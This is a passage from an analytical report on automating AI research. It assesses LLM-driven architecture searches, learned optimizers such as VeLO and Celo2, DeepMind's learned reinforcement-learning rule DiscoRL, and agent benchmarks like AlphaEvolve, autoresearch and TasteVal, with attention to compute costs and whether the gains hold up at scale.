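Earlier searches chose from a fixed list of options, whereas a language model can write new code for a layer. Most of the recent work concerns linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every word with all earlier words, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, so its computation grows only in proportion to length.

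In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe ASI-ARCH, a system that started from DeltaNet, a hand-designed form of linear attention. People fixed the network's depth and width and supplied summaries of about 100 research papers. The system ran 1,773 experiments with models of 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of its designs passed a filter that required them to beat DeltaNet. The team tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and calls 105 of them state of the art.

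The label is generous, because it means only that a design beat the chosen linear-attention baselines in the team's own comparison, where each model trained on only about three tokens per parameter. The team also reports that the number of such designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. A constant chance of passing a fixed test would produce the same trend, so the trend does not show that the designs kept getting better.

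Five searched designs were then scaled up to 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, against 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, which is also hand-designed. The weakest of the five scored below Mamba2. The noise may be nearly as large as these gaps, since Gated DeltaNet, a later refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.6 points below the original, with a drop of 6.6 points on a single reading test. The searched designs also processed 18 to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet in training. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the searched designs got more computing time.

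The search relied heavily on existing ideas. The team used a language model to trace the source of each design idea, and the model attributed 52% to the supplied papers, 38% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10% to original invention. Among the 105 selected designs, it attributed only 7% to original invention.

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) extends the system to other parts of AI development. Its architecture results come from the same run as those in the ASI-ARCH paper, so they are not a replication. The two papers also differ on how much data was used to train the 1.3-billion-parameter models. *ASI-Evolve* reports 100 billion tokens, and the ASI-ARCH paper reports 15 billion. The new result in *ASI-Evolve*, on training data, is larger. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 44.1% on 18 tests when trained on text that the system had cleaned, compared with 40.2% on the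 original text and 42.4% on the best human-curated collection.

Liu, An and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. They gave sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering, and had them propose changes to Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a hand-designed architecture from 2026. People fixed the depth, width, feed-forward layers and optimizer settings. The team rejected any design that took more than 1.2 times as long per training step as GDN2, and used fewer training tokens for designs that needed more computation.

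The search trained and tested 63 candidates at 150 million parameters. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory that gives every query the same background information. After each token, it corrects this shared memory first and leaves the remaining error to GDN2's main memory. At 1.3 billion parameters and equal training compute, it beat GDN2 in every category:

| Measure | GDN2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
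|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| Finding planted facts in long text | 66.9% | 67.3% |
| Answering questions from real documents | 32.5% | 33.4% |

The gain over the best of all the baselines is smaller. An older version of Gated DeltaNet scored 33.2% on real documents, and Kimi Delta Attention scored 53.9% on common sense. The perplexities imply that the new design's loss was about 0.7% below GDN2's. If loss falls as C^−0.05, where C is compute, that is an efficiency gain of about 1.15×. The 63 inner runs together used roughly as much compute as one of the 1.3-billion-parameter runs, excluding the compute for GPT-6 Astra.

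In *Discovered, Not Designed*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) let GPT-5.5 change almost any part of a 185-million-parameter language model except its data, batch size and number of training steps. Five searches trained candidates on 2% or 5% of the data and shared their results. The best candidates then had to pass tests on about 10% of the data before a full run. A complete search took thousands of GPU-hours.

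The best candidate improved average accuracy on seven tests by 2.48% in relative terms, or about one percentage point. Of the 39 candidates trained in full, 13 gained at least 1%. When the team used the same GPU compute for searches that trained every candidate in full, none of the 70 candidates gained 1%, so the proxy runs helped.

The successful changes adjusted the Muon optimizer, altered how the model encodes word positions, or averaged the weights saved late in training. The search was free to redesign the architecture, but none of its successes was a new architecture. The best candidate used weight averaging, which people had introduced years earlier.

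### Where the parts of current models came from

Many developers of open-weight models publish their architectures, so it is possible to trace the main parts.

| Part | What it does | Example of use | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | draws information from earlier words | nearly all | people |
| RMSNorm | keeps signals at a steady size | Gemma 3 | people |
| Rotary position encoding | marks the order of words | Gemma 3 | people |
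| Mixture of experts | activates only some weights per token | DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 | people |
| Multi-head latent attention | compresses attention's stored data | DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 | people |
| Gated DeltaNet | replaces attention in some layers | Qwen3-Next | people |
| SwiGLU | activation function with a gate | DeepSeek-V3 | people, with a partly searched ingredient |
| Squared ReLU | activation function | Nemotron-H | search |

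SwiGLU is a mixed case. Noam Shazeer of Google designed it by hand in 2020, but he built it around Swish, a smooth activation function that an automatic search at Google had picked out in 2017. People had proposed the same function a year before the search, though the search probably helped popularize it.

Search has had a larger role in shrinking finished models. Nvidia made Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) by searching Meta's Llama 3.1 for layers to remove or simplify so that the model would run faster. The changes cut it from 405 billion parameters to 253 billion. This search was easier than the others because each candidate block could be trained to imitate the block it replaced, without a new training run for the whole model. The makers of Claude, GPT and Gemini publish too little about their architectures for outsiders to trace the parts in the same way.

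### Why so few searched designs survived

One explanation follows the common reading of the bitter lesson, that scaling up a simple design works best. NASNet's lead on ImageNet was 3.1 points among phone-sized models but 1.2 points among the largest, and the Evolved Transformer's gain was also greatest at the smallest size. A design that mainly makes better use of few parameters loses its value once a laboratory can train larger models. Simple designs also suit the hardware because they consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which chips do very efficiently, whereas searched cells often have many small branches.

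But the Transformer doesn't fit this explanation well. It was a change of architecture, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it accounts for much of the progress in training efficiency up to 2023. So better architectures can help a great deal at scale, and it is unclear why people, rather than automated searches, found this one.

The other explanation is that the searches were too restricted, or needed too much compute, to succeed. NASNet's 13 operations were convolutions, pooling and a direct copy of the input. No combination of these makes attention, so that search could not have found the Transformer with any amount of compute. AutoML-Zero searched a much less restricted space but had only enough compute for tiny tasks. Li and Talwalkar's results also fit this explanation, because when random choices do nearly as well as clever ones, there is little left in the space for a better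 search to find.

Language models have widened the range of architectures that searches can explore, but this has not produced a breakthrough so far. That is some evidence that restricted search spaces are not the only problem. The inner training runs have stayed very small, at 20 to 185 million parameters, and a search that tests designs at only one small size cannot select for an advantage that grows with scale.

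Context-First DeltaNet is one of the few recent designs with results at two well-separated sizes and equal training compute. At 150 million parameters, its loss was about 0.9% lower than GDN2's on one text collection and 1.1% lower on another. At 1.3 billion, it was about 0.7% lower on both. This is weak evidence because there was only one run per size, but so far the gain looks more like Muon's, which may shrink as models grow, than like the Transformer's.

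## Have learned optimizers and learned training rules repaid their cost?

No learned optimizer has yet shown a clear advantage over the best hand-designed ones in training large language models. The largest attempt, Google's VeLO, used about 4,000 TPU-months and fell behind ordinary optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters. Newer learned optimizers take only a few GPU-hours to produce and work on larger models, but they rely heavily on hand-designed parts. Learned training rules have done better in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. One from Google DeepMind has outperformed hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games.

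### What a learned optimizer computes

Adam changes every weight by a fixed formula. It keeps a running average of the weight's recent gradients and another of their squares, and moves the weight by roughly

change = −η × (average gradient) / √(average squared gradient)

A learned optimizer computes the change with a small neural network instead. In a common design, which Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky explain in *Celo2* (2026), this network has only 197 weights of its own. It takes in 39 numbers for each weight of the model in training, such as the weight's value, its gradient, and running averages of the gradient over roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. It produces a direction d and a magnitude s, and the weight changes by

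change = −0.001 × d × e^(0.001 × s)

The optimizer repeats this calculation, using the same 197 numbers, for every weight in the model, so it can in principle train a model of any size.

Meta-training looks for good values of those numbers. If φ stands for the optimizer's weights and w_t for the model's weights after t steps, the outer problem is

minimize over φ: average over tasks of (1/T) × [L(w₁) + L(w₂) + … + L(w_T)]

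where each inner run follows

w_{t+1} = w_t + f(φ; w_t, gradient, running averages)

Here L is the model's loss, T is the length of the run, and f is the optimizer's network. VeLO and Celo2 both adjust φ with evolution strategies, which compare models trained with slightly different versions of the optimizer.

The average in the outer problem rewards fast progress early in a run. VeLO's developers instead used only the final loss, L(w_T), which matters more to most users. The resulting optimizer could let the loss stall or rise partway through training.

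### VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to improve learned optimizers by scaling them up, an approach that had worked in language and vision. Like Clune, they expected meta-learned algorithms to replace every hand-designed part of training.

For each weight matrix in the model, VeLO runs a recurrent network with 512 units that takes in summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. This network generates the weights of a tiny second network, which updates the individual entries of the matrix. This lets VeLO raise and lower its step size during a run, so the user only has to specify the number of training steps and doesn't have to choose a learning rate or a schedule.

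The team generated training tasks by combining model types, datasets and sizes at random. The tasks included training image classifiers, small language models and other learned optimizers. To keep the inner runs short, the team used a program to predict how long each task would take and favoured the fast ones. In the first of four phases, each update to VeLO's weights used about 131,000 tasks. The team trained every model to completion, usually for 200 to 20,000 steps. Persistent evolution strategies would have allowed updates to VeLO partway through a run, but full runs made it easier to target the final loss and to divide the work among distant data centres.

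Meta-training VeLO took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips, many of them otherwise idle. The team also intervened during the run. When results on some test tasks got worse, they returned to an earlier version and doubled the batch size. When VeLO did badly on long runs, they raised the maximum run length from 20,000 to 200,000 steps. They could do only one full-scale run, and they describe the procedure as ad hoc and hard to replicate.

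Moudgil and colleagues put VeLO's training compute at about ten times GPT-3's, which would be roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months could have supplied that much only if every chip ran near the top speed of the best TPUs of the time. Metz and colleagues report that their chips' matrix units were less than 10% utilized, because the tasks consisted of small operations poorly suited to TPUs. Training VeLO therefore probably took no more arithmetic than training GPT-3, although it occupied the chips for as long as the higher figure implies.

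The main result came from 83 test tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour. The researchers used VeLO to train a model for 10,000 steps on each task, then measured how many steps Adam needed to reach the same loss. Adam needed more than four times as many steps on about half of the tasks, and more than 16 times as many on 14%.

Part of that speedup probably comes from the baseline, which was Adam with a tuned learning rate that was apparently held constant during each run. VeLO shrank its steps near the end, and its loss then dropped sharply. Lowering the learning rate by hand has a similar effect. A tougher comparison used NAdamW, a relative of Adam, with a decaying learning rate and the best of 1,000 settings for each task. A single VeLO run still beat it on more than 85% of the tasks, so VeLO was a very good optimizer for small models like those it had trained on.

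The learned optimizer VeLO did much worse on larger models. It fell behind a tuned Adam on an image model with 650 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned optimizer, even though VeLO used batches four times as large. Few of its meta-training tasks had used models with even 25 million parameters. Its results also deteriorated in runs of more than about 200,000 steps, the longest used in its meta-training. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

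### The independent test

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group: predicting clicks on adverts (Criteo), reconstructing MRI scans (FastMRI), classifying photographs (ImageNet) and predicting the properties of molecules (OGBG). They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers and left those at their default settings, which should have favoured VeLO.

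After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss only on the molecules and the lowest validation loss only on ImageNet. The team also set a performance target for each task and measured how many seconds each optimizer took to reach it. The table compares VeLO with the best hand-designed optimizer for each kind of target.

| Task | Training target, Adam | Training target, VeLO | Validation target, NAdamW | Validation target, VeLO |
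|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 3,746 | not reached | 6,939 | not reached |
| FastMRI | 5,817 | not reached | not reached | 5,728 |
| ImageNet | 48,341 | not reached | 63,502 | 62,587 |
| OGBG | 9,277 | 13,215 | not reached | 8,779 |

VeLO did badly at reducing the training loss, which was the goal of its meta-training. But it reached three of the four validation targets in time, more than any hand-designed optimizer. Rezk and colleagues suggest this was partly because VeLO was worse at training. Several of these models overfit when trained too long, and VeLO's slower steps had the same effect as stopping early. When the team counted steps instead of seconds, Adam scored higher than VeLO on validation too.

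Rezk and colleagues also dispute that VeLO needs no tuning, because its results depend on the run length that the user enters. When they entered three quarters of the true length, VeLO reached the Criteo training target but missed the one for OGBG. With the full length, it did the opposite. This is a weakness, but the decaying schedules that people use with Adam also require the run length in advance.

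Four tasks are too few to establish how often VeLO wins, but they do show that its fourfold speedup doesn't hold for ordinary training jobs in general. VeLO's developers had counted on spreading the compute used for meta-training across many such jobs.

### Celo2's 4.5 GPU-hours

Celo2 costs far less to produce because its developers made both the inner runs and the optimizer's job much smaller. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained it on four image-classification datasets with every picture shrunk to 8×8 pixels. The outer loop made 100,000 updates, each after 50 training steps on eight tasks in parallel, which comes to

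100,000 × 50 × 8 = 40 million inner steps

or twice that if each task used a pair of runs.

The networks in Celo2's meta-training tasks have only a few thousand weights, so all the arithmetic together probably comes to around 10^15 FLOP, give or take a factor of several. The team later tested Celo2 on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, and a single training step of that model takes about 8 × 10^15 FLOP because it processes about a million tokens. With so little arithmetic in meta-training, most of the 4.5 hours must have gone on overhead, such as moving data and launching tiny calculations. With run lengths averaging about 4,300 steps, a single update in VeLO's first phase took over 500 million inner steps, more than ten times as many as all of Celo2's meta-training.

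Celo2 nevertheless remained stable on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and reached a lower loss than both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW. On an image model trained for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as the longest meta-training run, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps. It roughly matched AdamW on three Atari games, where VeLO stopped improving early.

People supplied much of what makes this work:

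- The input numbers come from Adam and Adafactor, two hand-designed optimizers.
- A normalization step divides each matrix's update by its typical size, so the learned network decides only the pattern of the update.
- Muon's orthogonalization evens out the update across directions.
- Ordinary Adam handles biases and the tables that turn words into numbers.
- The user chooses the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay.

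Normalization probably matters most for transfer. A network trained on tiny models can't learn how large a step a billion-parameter model can tolerate, but with normalization it doesn't need to. The team tested this with a simpler version of Celo2 on a 30-million-parameter language model. The validation loss was 3.81 with normalization and 3.96 without it. Task augmentation, which randomly rescales the weights of the training tasks so that the optimizer is trained on more varied gradients, had a larger effect: the loss was 4.42 without it.

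These tests also show that the 4.5 GPU-hours cover only the final meta-training run. The researchers meta-trained more than a dozen variants and compared them on a language model, so they ran their own outer loop around the automatic one. The total compute was still small. But sweeping seven learning rates for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the kind of tuning VeLO was meant to spare its users, would take about 500 H100-hours, at around 70 per run.

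In one test on a 124-million-parameter model, Celo2 and Muon differed only in what they orthogonalized, which was a running average of the gradient for Muon and the output of a learned network for Celo2. The final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon, a difference that could easily be noise. Celo2's default version did slightly worse than Muon, at 3.3679. Most of Celo2's lead over AdamW could therefore come from the orthogonalization step, which Muon's designers invented.

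Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam, and the orthogonalization makes training take about 1.3 times as long. Its lead over AdamW would shrink or vanish if both had the same training time.

### Starting from an expert

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, kept Celo2's design and changed the meta-training. Inner runs usually start from random weights every time, so the optimizer is meta-trained repeatedly on the beginning of a run but rarely on the later stages, where it tends to fail. To reduce this waste, their method, ELO, saves the model at the point of lowest loss in each stretch of training and starts 80% of new stretches from a saved model.

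Starting so late made meta-training unstable, because the optimizer faced difficult situations before it had learned the basics. ELO therefore has it copy a hand-designed expert first. The outer loop minimizes

(1 − α) × (difference from the expert's update) + α × (loss on the task)

and α rises from 0 to 1 over the course of meta-training. When the team applied ELO to Celo2, the best expert was Muon. The learned optimizer therefore began by imitating Muon and then had the chance to improve on it.

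On small models, with 30 million and 124 million parameters, the ELO version of Celo2 reached a lower validation loss than Muon. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon did better, although the ELO version still beat AdamW and the original Celo2. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. If Muon's advantage over AdamW fades in larger models, as some studies suggest, the learned optimizer's advantage seems to fade faster.

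Meta-training took less than seven hours on one H100, so the compute needed for a single search is no longer the obstacle. Choosing the search's settings is harder, because the best setting in a small test can be worse for language models. In a test on small images, continuing only 10% of stretches from a saved model worked best. In training the 124-million-parameter language model, larger shares did better, and the team chose 80%.

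### Lion, a formula instead of a network

A search can also look for a formula that people can read. Chen, Liang and colleagues at Google published Lion in 2023, after an evolutionary search over short programs that started from AdamW. Its update takes three lines:

u = sign(β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g)

new w = w − η × (u + λ × w)

new m = β₂ × m + (1 − β₂) × g

Here g is the gradient, m is its running average, λ sets the weight decay, and β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly older gradients fade. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, so every weight moves the same distance before weight decay. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

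A programmer can add Lion to existing code in minutes, and a researcher can work out from its formula why it might fail. VeLO's users had to load a trained network, and even its developers could study that network's behaviour only by experiment. Lion's short formula makes it easier to adopt whether or not it trains models better. Wen, Hall and colleagues compared Lion and other optimizers with a well-tuned AdamW, and none was more than about 1.4 times as fast.

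### Learned rules for reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning rule must specify what an agent should predict and how its predictions should change its behaviour, as well as how to turn gradients into weight changes, because rewards can arrive long after the actions that earned them. People have worked out such rules over decades. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues had a program learn a rule in toy environments. The program rediscovered bootstrapping, the idea behind Sutton's temporal-difference learning, and the rule also worked on Atari games to some extent.

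DiscoRL, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, is a much larger version of this approach. Each agent has a policy, which chooses its actions, and makes predictions that initially have no meaning. A second network, the meta-network, defines the loss that the agent minimizes, so it determines both what the predictions come to stand for and how the policy changes. Discovery then works as follows:

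1. Hundreds of agents play different games, and all of them learn by the loss that the shared meta-network defines. The meta-network starts out random, so at first they learn almost nothing useful.
2. The system measures how well the agents perform after learning.
3. It calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected that performance, by differentiating through the agents' own learning.
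4. It adjusts the meta-network and repeats the process.

After discovery, the meta-network stays fixed and can train new agents in other environments. Some of the predictions signaled upcoming large rewards, and others signaled how uncertain the agent's policy would soon be.

The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (davidlxu, 2026), it scored 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. The score averages the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1.

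Because Disco57 had learned from the same games, its results elsewhere better test whether it found a general rule. Oh and colleagues applied it without further meta-training to ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They also tried Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which involve survival, dungeon exploration and box-pushing puzzles. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on a number of these benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more parameters, and much more data, than those used in discovery, a kind of transfer that VeLO lacked.

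Adding ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the discovery set produced a second version, Disco103, which did better than the first on environments that neither had learned from. Performance rose with the number and variety of environments and with total experience. These partly increased together, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from variety and how much from extra compute.

Discovering Disco57 took 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours, and Disco103 took 2,048 cores for 60 hours. That is about 90 and 170 core-months, a few percent of what VeLO used. Finding the best rule took about as much play as three full experiments on each Atari game. The DeepMind researchers argue that this compares well with designing rules by hand, which usually takes many more experiments as well as the researchers' time.

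The comparison is plausible but incomplete. Three experiments per game measures the agents' experience, which takes more computation when the system must also differentiate through their learning. The figure covers one successful discovery run and leaves out the trials that went into designing the meta-network. There is no agreed total for hand-designed rules. It is also unclear whether a neural network is the best form for a learned rule. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point to a severe lack of comparisons between approaches in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

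DiscoRL has the strongest case so far for having been worth the compute used to discover it, at least in game-playing research. DeepMind has released the code and the weights of Disco103, so other groups can use the rule without repeating the search. But its benchmarks are games and simulated environments, so they don't show whether the rule would help with the reinforcement learning that developers now use on language models.

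### What VeLO and Celo2 show about scale

VeLO took about 650,000 times as many chip-hours as Celo2 and did worse on large models. The two projects also differed in almost everything else, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that more compute in the outer loop produces better learning algorithms.

| | VeLO | Celo2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-training | about 2.9 million TPU-hours | 4.5 GPU-hours |
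| Tasks | thousands, of many kinds | four, with tiny images |
| Goal | lowest final loss | lowest average loss |
| Outer-loop update | after full runs | every 50 steps |
| Size of each training step | learned | chosen by the user |
| Large models | behind tuned baselines above about 500 million parameters | ahead of AdamW at 1.3 billion |

Celo2's task was easier because the user sets the step size. Its developers also knew where VeLO had failed and could borrow from Muon, which didn't exist in 2022. But Celo2 shows that a learned optimizer can work at 1.3 billion parameters without VeLO's compute. Extra compute might still help, though nobody has meta-trained Celo2's design at anything like VeLO's scale. Huang and colleagues think larger-scale meta-training would be crucial for better generalization, but they lacked the compute to try it.

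Some evidence supports them. VeLO improved greatly on long runs once its developers included long runs in meta-training, and DiscoRL improved with more varied environments. In both cases, the extra compute went into situations closer to those where the rule would later be used.

Meta-training directly on large language models quickly becomes impractical. Repeating Celo2's 40 million inner steps on the 1.3-billion-parameter model would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly as much as training GPT-3 and over 3,000 times as much as one full training run of the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Meta-training for large models therefore has to rely on much smaller inner runs, and in Celo2, people designed the normalization that helps a rule carry over from those runs to larger ones.

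## Do language-model agents make the outer loop cheaper?

Language-model agents can reduce the compute an outer loop needs when the score is clear and quick to measure. On eight research tasks with such scores, the best agent matched human experts while using less than half as much compute for inner runs. But agents waste a lot of GPU time in some settings, and they do worse when they have to judge for themselves what counts as progress.

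### Better guesses, fewer runs

A language model has read much of the published research on training neural networks, so its proposals should work more often than random changes. But producing them takes compute too. If a share q of proposals help, the compute per useful change is

(s × c + p) / q

where c is the compute for one inner run, s is the number of seeds, and p is now the compute for a single proposal.

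Suppose one in 1,000 random changes helps, compared with one in 50 changes proposed by an agent. Each test takes one GPU-hour, and the agent uses the equivalent of another half a GPU-hour to generate each proposal. Finding a useful change then takes, on average, 1,000 GPU-hours with random search and 75 with the agent. If each test took one second, random search would need about 0.3 GPU-hours and the agent about 25. Agents therefore help most when inner runs are long or when random changes almost never work.

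Letting an agent read the literature seems to help, though the evidence is thin. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent run about 100 experiments on an unusual image classifier over ten weeks. Its progress stalled, then recovered around the time the researchers let it search for papers. But they had also just let it change the code, not only the settings, so either change could explain the recovery.

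The program that manages the search also matters. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026) compared two such programs on a 26-circle packing puzzle, using the same mix of language models in both. OpenEvolve, an open-source system, took 115 rounds of four proposals to reach its score, while Bicker's own system, Aster, passed that score in five rounds. This is a developer's test on one puzzle, where each attempt is quick to score.

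Bicker also ran longer tests in which Aster wrote programs to predict activity in a zebrafish's brain. After 34 rounds, Aster matched the error of the best human-designed model, which had trained for 36 hours on 16 GPUs (576 GPU-hours). Each round ran for at most one or three hours on a single, slower GPU, so the whole search took at most 62 GPU-hours. That is a good result for an outer loop, although an earlier automated search had reached a lower error.

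### AlphaEvolve and the advantage of quick tests

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improves programs in a loop:

1. It puts earlier programs into a prompt for Google's Gemini models. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
2. The models write new versions of the program.
3. An automatic evaluator runs each version and scores it.
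4. The system stores the results and uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose which programs go into the next prompts.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication. This made the kernel, the small program that carries out that operation on a chip, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

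Testing a kernel takes little compute because it doesn't require training a model. The evaluator can run the kernel on sample matrices, check the answers and measure the time. Transfer is also much less of a problem than with a new architecture. If the faster kernel produces the same numbers, the model learns the same things. The laboratory can also time the kernel on the matrix sizes that the target run will use.

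The drawback is that the possible saving is small. If a kernel takes up a share f of training time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, the run gets shorter by

f × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19 × f

A 1% saving implies that this kernel took up about 5% of Gemini's training time, so no speedup of the kernel could have saved more than that. Google DeepMind also reports that work of this kind went from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence for automating searches with quick tests, but weak evidence about searches in which each test is a training run.

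### Five-minute training runs

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, applied the same idea to training language models in *autoresearch*. An agent edits a single file that contains a small language model, its optimizer and its training loop. It then trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU and measures the loss on held-out text. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it discards it and tries something else. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

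Giving every run the same five minutes makes very different changes comparable, since a bigger model that trains more slowly has to make up for taking fewer steps. It also makes the results depend on the hardware and the length of the run. *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, reproduces a session of 83 experiments in which the first change the agent kept was halving the batch size so that the model took more steps. Karpathy had recently sped up a larger model by raising its batch size to a million tokens, about four times what the agent chose. The best batch size for a five-minute run may be wrong for a longer one.

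The best-known result came from a longer session on a 12-layer model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes in two days, and about 20 of them lowered the loss. Karpathy then applied those changes to a 24-layer model and measured its "time to GPT-2", which Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) defines as the time eight H100 chips need to train a model that outscores OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2. That time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, an efficiency gain of about 1.12 times in training time.

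So the improvements transferred to a larger model, though one still tiny by current standards. People had recently achieved a larger gain by switching to a different training dataset, which cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or 27%, compared with the agent's 11%. The published version of autoresearch doesn't let the agent change the data, so the agent could not have found that improvement.

Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of searching automatically for settings and architectures. Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) reports Karpathy's reply that the old architecture searches were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. The experiment doesn't settle the argument, because it didn't include a conventional tuner with the same 700 runs. Many of the changes kept in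 the 83-run session were new values for learning rates and other settings, which a tuner could also have found.

### TasteVal's comparison with human experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the best measurement of how much compute an agent's choices save. It tests experimental taste, the ability to choose useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Its eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and defending models against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and keep them secret so that models can't learn the answers beforehand.

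The test separates research ideas from programming skill, because strong programming could otherwise make up for poor ideas. The model under test acts as the Researcher and describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 and is not told whether a human or a model is giving the instructions. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. The Researcher sees its validation scores, but a hidden test set determines the final result.

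Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many from leading laboratories and universities. The experts worked with the same Coder and limits, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the field. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each of the 20 models made six attempts per task, and all six counted. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because it sets their typical attempt against the best human one.

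The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed for a score / compute the model needed for the same score

The score used is the final score of whichever attempt did worse. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert reached in 40, its multiplier is 2.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
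| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Opus 5.5, the best model, therefore needed 2.3 times less experiment compute than the expert baseline. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and their results often differ by more than a factor of ten. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend, because a task that favours one model tends to favour the others too. From 2023 the multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since December 2025 it has doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0.

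The final scores showed no such acceleration. Measured from a deliberately weak solution, they doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Part of the difference may come from how slowly scores improve late in an attempt. Suppose an expert reaches 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.95 has a multiplier of 0.5, while one that passes 1.00 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.05 has a multiplier of 2. The second model's multiplier is four times as high, but its final score is only about 10% higher. Agents are quickly getting faster at reaching the experts' level, but the best designs they find are improving much more slowly.

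The agents' ideas fit this picture. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the agents' final submissions. Most of the weaker ones only tuned a known recipe, and most of the stronger ones combined known methods. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions, so the test may be too short to reward invention, or too easy to do well on with known methods.

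Agents could save more compute if they could predict an experiment's result without running it. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed about half the gap in accuracy between a baseline that assumes no change from the last score and the highest accuracy that random noise allows.

Separating the Researcher from the Coder does not seem to have hurt the models' performance, since Opus 4.8 had almost the same multiplier, 0.80, when it did both jobs. A bigger limitation is that every task runs on one chip and comes with a fast, reliable score. The multiplier also measures sequential work, so a value of 2 means that the same work takes half the time on the same hardware. A laboratory with half as many chips could not necessarily do that work in the same time.

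### The price of thinking

An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, whose cost was mostly salary. Forty GPU-hours at the paper's price of $2.50 per hour come to $100, so nearly two thirds of the agent's cost came from running language models. In this test, the proposer's share of the cost, p, was larger than the experiments' share.

More thinking may still be worth its cost when experiments use many GPUs. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement. The total cost rose by 53%, which is too much for a one-GPU experiment even if the improvement is real. If the experiments ran on a thousand GPUs, the extra tokens would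 be a tiny part of the total cost, and saving a quarter of the GPU time would easily cover them.

### Idle GPUs and unneeded runs

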